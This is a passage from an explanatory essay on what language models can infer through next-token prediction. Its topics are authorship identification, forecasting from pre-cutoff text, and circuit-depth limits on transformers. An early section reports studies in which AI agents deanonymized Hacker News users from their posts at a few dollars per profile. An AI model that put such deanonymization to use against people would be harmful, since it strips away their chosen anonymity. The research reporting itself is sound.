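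Several recent studies have tested how well models identify authors. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors, four of them researchers on related topics. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, each judging five machine-learning papers, did so 11% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 20%, so the human test was probably flawed, and it is a poor guide to how well a well-informed colleague could do.

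The model's own score also depended heavily on the other candidates. Gloire and Mitra counted how often the true author was in the smallest group of candidates to which the model gave a combined probability of at least 50%. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the group averaged 1.82 names and included the author 84% of the time. With the most closely matched candidates, it averaged 2.78 names and included the author 51% of the time. Random groups of that size would include the author about 56% of the time, so by this measure the model did no better than chance. It apparently relied mostly on matching authors to the topics they work on.

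More deliberation did not help. When one model reconsidered another's answers, the share of groups that included the author fell from 61% to 54%, even though the groups became larger. Gloire and Mitra conclude that a title and abstract contain only limited information about who wrote a paper. If so, the remaining barrier is missing information.

Extra computation can make a large difference with longer records, which contain more evidence. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. With the system set so that 99% of the matches it made were correct, comparing numerical summaries of the profiles found 4.4% of the true matches. Adding a model that reasoned about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%. The improvement came from making better use of clues already in the posts.

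In another test, Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents profiles of 338 Hacker News users, with names and links removed, and let them search the web. The agents correctly identified 226, and about 90% of the names they gave were right. The users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. The test did not compare the agents with humans, but Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. They see the main change as the cost, which was between $1 and $4 per profile.

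In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper ran a test closer to pure prediction, described in her article *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* in The Argument. She gave 125 words from an unpublished draft about a television series to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. It also identified her from a school progress report and an old college application essay. Its explanations were often nonsense, so they didn't show how it had reached its answers. It couldn't identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named other members of their social circle. Neither the training data nor the context linked these friends' style to their names.

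Piper's tests are anecdotes, and other evidence is less favorable to the models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged an author's age, with poorly calibrated confidence, in a case chosen to contradict the stereotype. Relying on a stereotype can lower a model's average loss if it is accurate for most writers, but overconfidence in it raises the loss on writers who don't fit it.

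Human baselines are still limited. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025), three people judged authorship in 100 samples and did worse than GPT-4o's best results, but they had no training in the task. A forensic linguist or a friend of the author would be a more demanding comparison.

These results show that models can extract information about authors from weak evidence, sometimes better than untrained people. They do not show that next-token prediction alone produced the ability, because developers train models such as Claude and GPT-4o further after the initial training on text, and the Hacker News agents could also search the web. A more direct test would take a model with only the initial training and measure how much adding the author's name at the top of a document lowers its loss on the rest. If the model had already inferred everything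 useful about the author, the name would make almost no difference.

### Invented words and predictable mistakes

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky gives an example that requires much more inference about the author. He imagines a mind that has to predict what you say. If you say the nonsense words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", it has to predict "mongo" from the first three words and your past posts. You could say whatever came into your head, but the predictor would have to model the thoughts behind it. Yudkowsky suggests that modeling a speaker in that much detail is noticeably harder than saying the word.

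In a reply under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Jan Kulveit agreed that training on human text does not limit a model to human intelligence, but argued that this example does not support that claim. He wrote that a mind able to make such a prediction would need so much data and such cheap computation that it would be far beyond superintelligence.

A predictor may need a lot of computation to infer from your posts the habits that make "mongo" likely. It may also lack information it needs, because the word could depend on the momentary state of your brain. Suppose a predictor that knows nothing about you would have a loss of 20 bits on "mongo", and your habits narrow the choice to about 1,000 equally likely words. Inferring those habits would save 10 bits, but no predictor could eliminate the other 10 from your posts alone. A complete record of your brain would supply the missing information,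 but simulating the brain might be infeasible.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about predicting a person's mistakes, and Kulveit replied by distinguishing systematic errors from random ones. In his view, the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it, whereas predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers.

A pupil might always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 52 − 38 the pupil writes 26 instead of 14, and for 71 − 45 they write 34 instead of 26. Once the predictor knows the rule, emulating it takes no more skill than the pupil has. But the predictor first has to infer the rule from a few wrong answers, by testing possible mistakes against them much as it would test possible values for the hidden cells of Rule 30. A good teacher can infer the rule too. If the pupil's pencil slips and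 they write 37 instead of 34, the predictor could not have known from the page that this would happen.

Yudkowsky adds that an actor can reproduce someone's mistakes without being prone to them. A predictor that has recognised the pupil's rule would give a high probability to 34 as the next answer, even if it could work out the correct answer, 26.

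## Papers and news written after the training data ends

A scientific paper from 2020 may report something that nobody knew in 2010. Yudkowsky used such papers as an example in a January 2023 comment on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post by ChristianKl. He imagined training a model only on science papers up to 2010, each with its date and title at the top, and then asking it to continue from titles and dates in 2020. He used this example and the hash list to argue that predicting human text arbitrarily well can demand arbitrarily high intelligence. He added the example of news stories in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, writing that perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict the next event before it happened.

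In the discussion under ChristianKl's post, one side doubted that any amount of training would let a model predict papers written after its training data ends. They argued that earlier papers don't fully determine the facts in later ones. For example, a paper on a newly discovered bacterium describes an organism that appears nowhere in the training data, and nobody could derive its properties from first principles. The other side replied that Charles Darwin saw an orchid with an unusual shape and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long tongue must exist. They suggested that papers from before 2010 might contain enough data for a sufficiently intelligent reader to work out much of what came later. The sceptics accepted that a reader could work out some later findings, but thought that a lot of important science consists of surprises. The other side answered that some findings are enough,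 because predicting them correctly still lowers the model's loss.

Both sides can be right about different sentences of the same paper. From an orchid that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a long tube, a biologist can infer a moth with a long tongue, but not the colour of the moth's wings or where a collector will catch one. As Yudkowsky claims, predicting 2020 papers from evidence before 2010 may reward abilities well beyond any scientist's, but only until the loss falls to the entropy of the papers given that evidence.

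### Three parts of the loss

Call the later text *X* and everything written before the cutoff *E*. Let *L*₀ be the loss on *X* of a predictor that knows the language but ignores the rest of the evidence in *E*, and let *L* be the loss of an actual model. Then

$$L_0 = \big(L_0 - L\big) + \big(L - H(X \mid E)\big) + H(X \mid E)$$

The first term is what the model already gets from past evidence. The second is what more reasoning about the same evidence could add, and the third is what could come only from observation.

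Suppose a paper from 2020 reports the temperature at which a new bacterium grows best, and 32 values are equally likely to someone who knows nothing about bacteria. That person's uncertainty is 5 bits. The title mentions a hot spring, and a model that has read about similar species narrows the range to 8 values, which removes 2 bits. A better model might combine scattered findings about heat-resistant proteins and narrow it to 4 values, which removes 1 more. Someone has to grow the bacterium to remove the last 2 bits.

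Nobody can calculate *H*(*X* | *E*) for real papers, so experiments can measure the second part only indirectly. If two predictors have the same evidence but one has a lower loss, the difference was avoidable. If nobody can do better, the remaining loss could come from any of the three barriers, including infeasible computation such as simulating the evolution of the bacterium.

In mathematics, the observational part can be close to zero, because the axioms determine whether a provable statement is true. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*). The only barrier to predicting whether the conjecture was true would have been computational.

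### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that can be given a version of Yudkowsky's test. They trained the model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then measured the model's surprise at each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day".

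Surprise is measured in bits per byte, which is the model's total loss on a description, in bits, divided by the description's length in bytes. Each character of ordinary English text takes one byte, so a surprise of 1.2 on a 100-character description means a total loss of 120 bits. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens.

Levine and colleagues plotted the average surprise for each decade. It increased after the 1930 cutoff, most noticeably for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025 and reported averages for each side of the cutoff. They tested their own TypewriterLM, several other models trained on old text, and the modern Llama 3.1.

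| Model | Cutoff | Surprise before | Surprise after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 0.36 |

For talkie, a later event described in 100 characters costs about 47 bits more than an earlier one. Llama's surprise stays roughly flat across the three centuries, so descriptions of recent events are not simply harder to predict for every model. (Its own increase rests on just 38 events after 2023.)

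The increase depends on both the model's memory of earlier events, many of which its training data probably covered, and its foresight about later ones. It therefore doesn't isolate the part of the loss that only observation could remove. A smaller increase could reflect better foresight, but it could also reflect a poorer memory. To measure foresight alone, researchers would need to know how high talkie's surprise would be if it had learned nothing about where the world of 1930 was heading, which is the *L*₀ of the formula. Surprise also starts to rise shortly before each cutoff, perhaps because historians had written little about the most recent events.

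Asking the model directly doesn't help much. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the chat version of talkie predicted no second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its output also included a warning of possible conflict between China and Japan. Many well-informed people in 1930 would have given a similar answer, and as with the drug trials, one outcome can't show whether a probability was well chosen.

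### Leaked texts and new words

Two problems distort the surprise measurements in opposite directions. The first is that text from after the cutoff can get into the training data, which makes later events look more predictable than they were. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but an early version of talkie could still produce the names of laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

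Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two leaks in their model to the way libraries date periodicals. The catalogue may date every volume of a series to the year the series began. The journal of the US House of Representatives started in 1789, so a volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed a filter for text from before 1914. An early version of the model could then explain what the act did.

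To estimate how common such leaks are, they asked each model about events before and after its cutoff. The chat version of talkie gave the correct year and some further correct detail for 34.5% of the earlier events and almost none of the 1,025 later ones. When the year wasn't required, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. These results suggest that the model can recite very few facts from after its cutoff. They are weaker evidence about fainter leaks, because the model also failed the stricter test on most of the earlier events, which its training data could have covered. A leak too faint to produce a correct answer could still slightly raise the probability that the model assigns to a description of the event.

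New vocabulary, by contrast, makes later events look less predictable. In *A Model of the Language Process* (2026), Duderstadt and Helm, whose work inspired the talkie test, studied American English from 1990 to 2019. In the 1990s, the words that could replace "cell" in a sentence mostly came from biology or described places of confinement. By the 2000s, they also included words related to phones. A model that predicts "wall" after "cell" will have a high loss on "cell phone", even if it predicted that people would carry telephones in their pockets. The version of the test by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also scores a final sentence giving the year of the event. A model that has rarely seen "1969" as a date may assign the number a low probability whatever happened that year.

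An unfamiliar style can lower a model's accuracy even when a passage contains no new information. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tested models on choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed items that required modern knowledge and had a language model rewrite 2,048 of the rest in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The accuracy of one modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. The change for talkie was not significant, which suggests that it is less affected by differences in style than the other old-text models. *Chronologic* (2026) reports a related failure on long-answer questions about the past, where modern models sometimes scored below random guessing because they assigned higher probabilities to answers in modern English than to authentic ones.

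Leakage is normal in ordinary training. Developers shuffle the documents, so a model may read a history of the 1960s before it reads a newspaper from 1962, and can then predict the newspaper from memory. One commenter under ChristianKl's post thought that even an extremely intelligent model would probably fail the 2010-to-2020 test because its training had never required it to predict the future from the past alone. Duderstadt and Helm saw a mild version of this problem. They put the year at the start of every training document, but when they had the model complete "President ___ made a speech today", Obama was the most likely answer for every year from 1990 to 2019. The model did contain the right information, because they recovered the presidents' actual terms when they instead measured how well each president's name fitted each year and combined the results using Bayes' theorem.

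### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would test the second part of the loss, which comes from conclusions that a model could draw from existing evidence with more reasoning.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could not have done what Einstein did. Einstein had too few relevant observations to find his premises by induction, and he could not deduce them because deduction only draws consequences from premises. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and that language models have no mechanism for it. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly have done the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions.

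Scarce data is a weaker obstacle than this suggests. Einstein reached general relativity by reasoning from evidence that other physicists of his time also had, without new observations. But that evidence did not make the theory certain. Other physicists were proposing rival theories of gravity, so a calibrated predictor in 1911 would have had to divide its probability among several kinds of theory. Astronomers supplied some of the missing information in 1919 by measuring how the sun bends starlight.

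Early attempts at the test have mostly failed. According to Zhang, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it observations that led to modern physics. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Usually it imitated the language of old physics books. Zhang also describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, who gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

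These failures don't show how much the evidence implied. When talkie came out in April 2026, Levine and colleagues knew of no larger model trained only on historical text, but it is far smaller than the leading modern systems. A model that small could fail because it had too little training as easily as because it lacks any mechanism for inventing explanations.

### Real and altered results

Comparing two versions of the same passage avoids much of the vocabulary problem. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues did this with neuroscience in BrainBench, a 2024 test introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in 2023 and produced a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For instance, if the original reported that a brain region became more active, the altered version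 might report that it became less active. Human experts had to pick the real abstract. For the models, the researchers counted the version with the lower loss as the model's choice.

The models were right 81% of the time on average and the experts 63%, or 66% among experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the topic. A calibrated predictor that was always 81% sure of its choice would have a loss of 0.70 bits on the question of which version was real, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. If it were always 63% sure, its loss would be 0.95 bits. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods to judge the result.

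The experts therefore missed something that earlier papers implied about these results. The models may not have found it by reasoning. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), some of the same researchers trained a model with only 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text, more than any scientist has time to read, and it performed as well as the experts. A model that small has little capacity for elaborate reasoning, so its success suggests that statistical patterns in the literature account for much of this performance. The test may also be flawed, because someone who rewrites a result may leave traces in the wording that a language model can detect.

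### Which research idea will work better?

Later studies turned to AI research, where new results appear constantly and are easy to score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a system could predict from descriptions of two research ideas which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system was GPT-4.1 with extra training on older pairs and a tool for finding relevant papers. It chose correctly in 77% of the 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training cutoff. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even with the same tool.

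The gap between those two systems is evidence about the second part of the loss. Both could look up the same papers, so o3 can't have failed because information was still unavailable. The other system learned to use the available information by training on 6,000 earlier pairs. It scored 64% on the pairs from language-processing research, while human experts scored 49%. Because the experts did no better than chance, this comparison doesn't show how well the best-informed specialist could do.

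Journals and conferences favour ideas that worked, so published ideas are an unusual sample. The researchers also tested the system on unpublished projects, whose results could not have leaked, and it was 64% accurate. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) again found that training on past outcomes matters more than general ability. Small models with this training matched or beat frontier models.

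A harder version asks for the number itself. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), models read a description of an experiment and predicted the score it would report. To rule out leaks, the researchers collected 79 results from 52 new papers and had the models predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 with web search was off by 14.1 points on average, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the real scores. If the scores and predictions followed a bell-shaped distribution, that correlation would save a predictor about

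$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1}{1 - 0.78^2} \approx 0.7 \text{ bits}$$

on each score. Stating a score between 0 and 100 to the nearest point can take more than 6 bits, so most of the loss on the number would remain. How much of it a better reasoner could remove is unknown. Some must depend on details that the description leaves out, and some on chance in training the models.

### Models against skilled forecasters

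The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The questions cover politics, finance and other subjects, and have no answer yet when the forecasters respond.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Like the loss used in training, the score is lowest on average when forecasters report the probabilities they actually believe.

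*Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the early ForecastBench results. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best models of 2024 scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they also saw the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets. A calibrated forecaster who was equally confident about every question would need to be right 89% of the time to score 0.096, and 84% of the time to score 0.136.

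The models have improved since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, researchers at the institute extrapolated the trend linearly and projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In September 2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) said the gap had narrowed but not closed. It cites work from 2025 for this, so it doesn't show how the newest models compare.

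Testing a model on past events cannot replace waiting for new ones, because the model may already have read the outcome. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites research showing that telling a model to forget what it learned after a certain date does not make it behave as if it had never learned it. Forecasting questions also ask for the probability of an event, which is a different task from predicting what someone will write about it.

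The superforecasters' lead over the public shows that some of the public's error was avoidable, but better reasoning may not account for all of the difference, because superforecasters may also look up more information. Models that search the web may likewise differ in both their reasoning and the information they find. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four leading models, which researched each of the tournament's 104 matches and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss before kickoff. Ding and colleagues report that the models can differ in calibration and betting decisions even when they predict the same results. Agreement on results could mean that the models had extracted nearly everything the evidence contained, or that they had read the same match previews and made the same mistakes.

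*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that social events are predictable only up to a limit, and that nobody knows where that limit is. Researchers could investigate it by varying the evidence and the reasoning separately. If the same model forecasts a match a month ahead and again an hour before kick-off, the fall in its loss measures how much the extra month of news helped. If the model gets ten times as long to think about a fixed set of documents, any fall in its loss must come from reasoning.

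## An answer printed without its working

In ordinary training, a language model gets about the same amount of computation before every token, whether the token completes a common phrase or gives the result of a long calculation. A person forecasting a match, by contrast, can think for as long as they like before giving a probability.

Writers often calculate off the page and print only the result. A biologist might list the lengths and weights of 40 fish and then report that the correlation between them is 0.83. The list determines this figure, so its entropy given the list is zero. The biologist got the figure by pressing a key, but a predictor has to finish the whole calculation before predicting the first digit. If the biologist had printed the working, the predictor could have spread the calculation over hundreds of tokens.

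### Layers and tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer updates every list using the previous layer's output for that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the network converts the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token. A network with 48 layers makes 48 updates in sequence, however hard the next token is to predict. The amount of arithmetic per prediction grows somewhat with the length of the text, because there are more earlier tokens to process, but not with the difficulty of the prediction.

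A longer text lets the network do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. If the network works out a partial result in layer 30 while processing an early token, later tokens can use that result only from layer 31 upwards. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that information can therefore travel through at most as many steps as there are layers. Writing a token gets round this limit, because the network reads the new token from the first layer. In a 48-layer network, a result that took all 48 layers to compute can then go through another 48.

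In ordinary training, the model reads text that someone else has already written, so it can't insert notes of its own. If the author left out the working, the model has only its layers with which to compute the answer.

### Five cups

Suppose each line of a text starts with five cups in the order A B C D E, lists a series of swaps, and ends with the final order. The swap 2–5 exchanges the cups in second and fifth place. Here is a line with eight swaps, including the working that the author doesn't print:

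| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | B A C D E |
| 2–5 | B E C D A |
| 3–4 | B E D C A |
| 1–5 | A E D C B |
| 2–3 | A D E C B |
| 4–5 | A D E B C |
| 1–3 | E D A B C |
| 2–4 | E B A D C |

The author may have shuffled real cups and written down the result without calculating anything. A predictor that can write down the order after each swap can work out the next order from just the previous one and a single swap, so the thousandth swap is as easy as the first.

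A network can't go through the swaps one by one in a single pass if there are more swaps than layers. But it can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, handling all the pairs at once. The first two swaps together make the rearrangement 25341, meaning that the cup that was second moves to first place, the cup that was fifth moves to second, and so on. The network can then combine these results in pairs too.

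| Round | Rearrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25341, 52431, 13254, 34125 |
| 2 | 15432, 25134 |
| 3 | 52143 |

Applying 52143 to A B C D E gives E B A D C, as before. This method needs three rounds for eight swaps, ten for 1,024 and 20 for about a million. A network with a fixed number of layers could use it only on lists of swaps up to a certain length.

If the swaps are random and the list is too long for the network, most of the loss on the final order remains. There are 120 possible orders, and knowing whether the number of swaps is even or odd rules out half of them. A predictor that only counts the swaps therefore has a loss of about 5.9 bits, compared with 6.9 for one that guesses among all 120 orders and zero for one that tracks the cups.

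### Why more layers seem necessary

A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, however long the list. Complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists. They express this doubt in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations called gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length *n*. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates check whether most of their inputs are on, which lets the circuit count. In the class NC¹, each gate reads only a few inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log *n*, like the number of rounds in the cup example.

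In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰ in one pass if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log *n*. David Barrington had shown in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this example to separate transformers that write intermediate steps from those that don't.

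*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) recounts that fixed-depth circuits can combine rearrangements of cups if the rearrangements break down into simple enough parts. This breakdown is possible with four cups but not with five.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, although *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture as widely believed. In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but this doesn't settle the conjecture. The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

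The same limit probably applies to other kinds of text. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* connects this kind of tracking to following characters in a story, analysing chess moves and working out what a program does. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, under the same conjecture, that a fixed-depth transformer without written steps can't always follow a chain of links to its end. A text might require this by listing, in random order, who reports to whom in a large company and then naming the person at the top of one chain of command.

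He and colleagues show that fixed-depth networks fail on most lists, not just some. Given a long enough random sequence of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, any such network does essentially no better than guessing, which has a one-in-60 chance of being right. This result also depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, since otherwise a fixed-depth circuit could solve the problem.

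The researchers tested the prediction by training small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the current order after every rearrangement succeeded at every length. When they erased these notes just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without notes did well on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Those with more layers handled longer sequences before this happened. Models that wrote fewer notes than there were rearrangements did not solve the task.

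### What written steps and extra layers add

A transformer that writes enough steps can solve problems far beyond TC⁰. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a fixed-depth transformer with *T* written steps can simulate any circuit of *T* gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews results showing that, with enough steps, such models can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can run any computer program.

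A few written steps add much less. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer remains within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only like log *n*, because there are then few enough possible sequences of steps for a wide circuit to check them all at once. Letting the number of layers grow like log *n* probably takes a transformer beyond TC⁰, because each new layer can update the lists for every token in the text. In the cups example, ten extra rounds of layers could combine 1,024 swaps, but ten written tokens could hold only a small part of the intermediate results.

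Making the network wider is not a practical substitute. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the text. Filler tokens, which give a model more positions to work with but carry no results, don't raise the limit either. He et al. prove that replacing a model's notes with filler reduces its accuracy to what a fixed-depth circuit could achieve.

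A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if it must answer in one pass, it cannot work out a problem that needs more steps than its layers can perform and has no shortcut. In 2023, some people argued from this limit that a language model could never give correct answers to computationally hard questions, but the argument fails for a model that can write notes or run a program first. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists dozens of new results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 7, 2026, including a faster way to multiply large matrices. A proof of this kind runs to thousands of tokens, and the model can use all the earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

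The old argument is still relevant to training on text that leaves out the working. A model may be able to track a thousand swaps when a user lets it write out the steps, and still have a loss of 5.9 bits when predicting the final order that someone else printed straight after the list of swaps.

### Gliders or the exact rule

A limit on computation can also change what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues studied this with Rule 54, the cellular automaton on which models made slow but steady progress in their 48-step experiment. Under this rule, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is on. Applying the rule repeatedly produces gliders, small patterns that move along the row and interact when they collide.

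The researchers trained models to predict a row of cells after 64 steps. Some models predicted the last row directly. Others wrote out intermediate rows first, and the most detailed version wrote the row after every fourth step, 16 rows in all. Four steps are easy to compute because each cell depends on only nine cells of the row four steps earlier. After 64 steps, a cell in a row of 64 can depend on the whole starting row.

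Finzi and colleagues compared the models by total message length, the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. In evaluating the unrolling model, they counted both the time needed to write the intermediate rows and the loss on those rows.

With little computation, the direct model had the shorter message. Its epiplexity rose as the budget grew, which suggests it was learning to recognise more kinds of glider and more of their collisions. Past a certain budget, the unrolling model suddenly became better, and both the message length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. It had probably learned the exact rule, which is very short to describe but takes a lot of computation to apply 64 times. Models that wrote only two, four or eight rows never had an advantage, probably because each jump was still too long to simplify the prediction enough.

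Finzi and colleagues used these measurements to infer what the models had learned, without examining the networks directly. The unrolling model also had unusual help, because its training data contained the intermediate rows. A text that printed only the first and last rows would reward accurate prediction just as much, but would give a model no examples of the steps in between.

A predictor with plenty of computation needs only the rule that generated the rows, but one with too little to apply the rule 64 times benefits from learning which patterns occur, how fast they move and what happens when they meet. The generator uses none of this knowledge. Here, limited computation makes a large collection of approximate concepts more useful than a short exact procedure. Similarly, in the chess experiment, the models learned more structure from the order that demanded more computation.

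Approximate concepts will probably remain useful for predicting natural text for a long time. Finzi and colleagues note that, in principle, a short program could predict much natural data by simulating the laws of physics, but no physically realisable observer would have enough computing power to run it. They therefore expect extra computation to reveal more structure in natural data, and describe the sudden simplification under Rule 54 as uncommon.

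Approximation helps only if the problem has useful approximate patterns. Rule 54 has gliders, but a long random list of swaps has almost no such patterns. A network with too few layers can count the swaps, which saves one bit, but no known partial method saves much more. The search for a random hash's plaintext also has almost no useful approximate patterns. The pressure to learn concepts therefore comes from tasks that take too much computation to solve exactly but can be solved roughly. People may be able to understand these concepts too, as mathematicians have catalogued the gliders of Rule 54.

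### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

Some wrong answers given without working have little to do with the limit on layers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gets the count right by first spelling out the word.

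Counting eight letters takes very little computation and is well within TC⁰. But a model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so it has to recall how each one is spelled before it can count. Spelling the word out puts the letters in the context, where the model can read them directly. R1 also had further training in reasoning, so comparing it with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the letters. Still, V3's errors show that a model can fail at a task well within what a network could compute in one pass, because training didn't produce the right procedure.

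### How much models can answer in one pass

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence on which questions need written steps. It reports results for two sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen, an open-weight model trained on R1's reasoning, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Subject | 14 billion parameters, no steps | 32 billion, no steps | 14 billion, with steps |
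|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36.5 | 46.0 | 86.0 |
| Physics | 34.5 | 42.5 | 80.0 |
| Chemistry | 34.0 | 39.0 | 74.5 |
| History | 54.0 | 62.5 | 61.5 |
| Law | 37.0 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Psychology | 62.0 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| All subjects | 48.4 | 56.5 | 68.9 |

In mathematics, the smaller model gained about five times as much from writing out steps as from being more than doubled in size. In history, law and psychology, the larger model without steps did at least as well as the smaller one with them. One would expect this if the mathematics questions mostly require sequential computation and the others mostly require knowledge, which a larger network can store more of. Differences of a few points within a subject could be due to chance.

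He and colleagues found a similar dependence on harder problems. They erased the notes of open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters before the models answered questions from MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the notes did not lower accuracy, because the finished notes often state the answer somewhere, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the notes did.

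Both studies probably underestimate what a single pass can do. Their models had learned to rely on written reasoning, and another model of the same size might do better if its training had rewarded immediate answers. Nobody knows the best accuracy a fixed-depth network could reach on MATH-500 or AIME, so the limit on layers may not explain the whole drop. The models are also much smaller than the leading systems.

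### Reasoning before predicting a token

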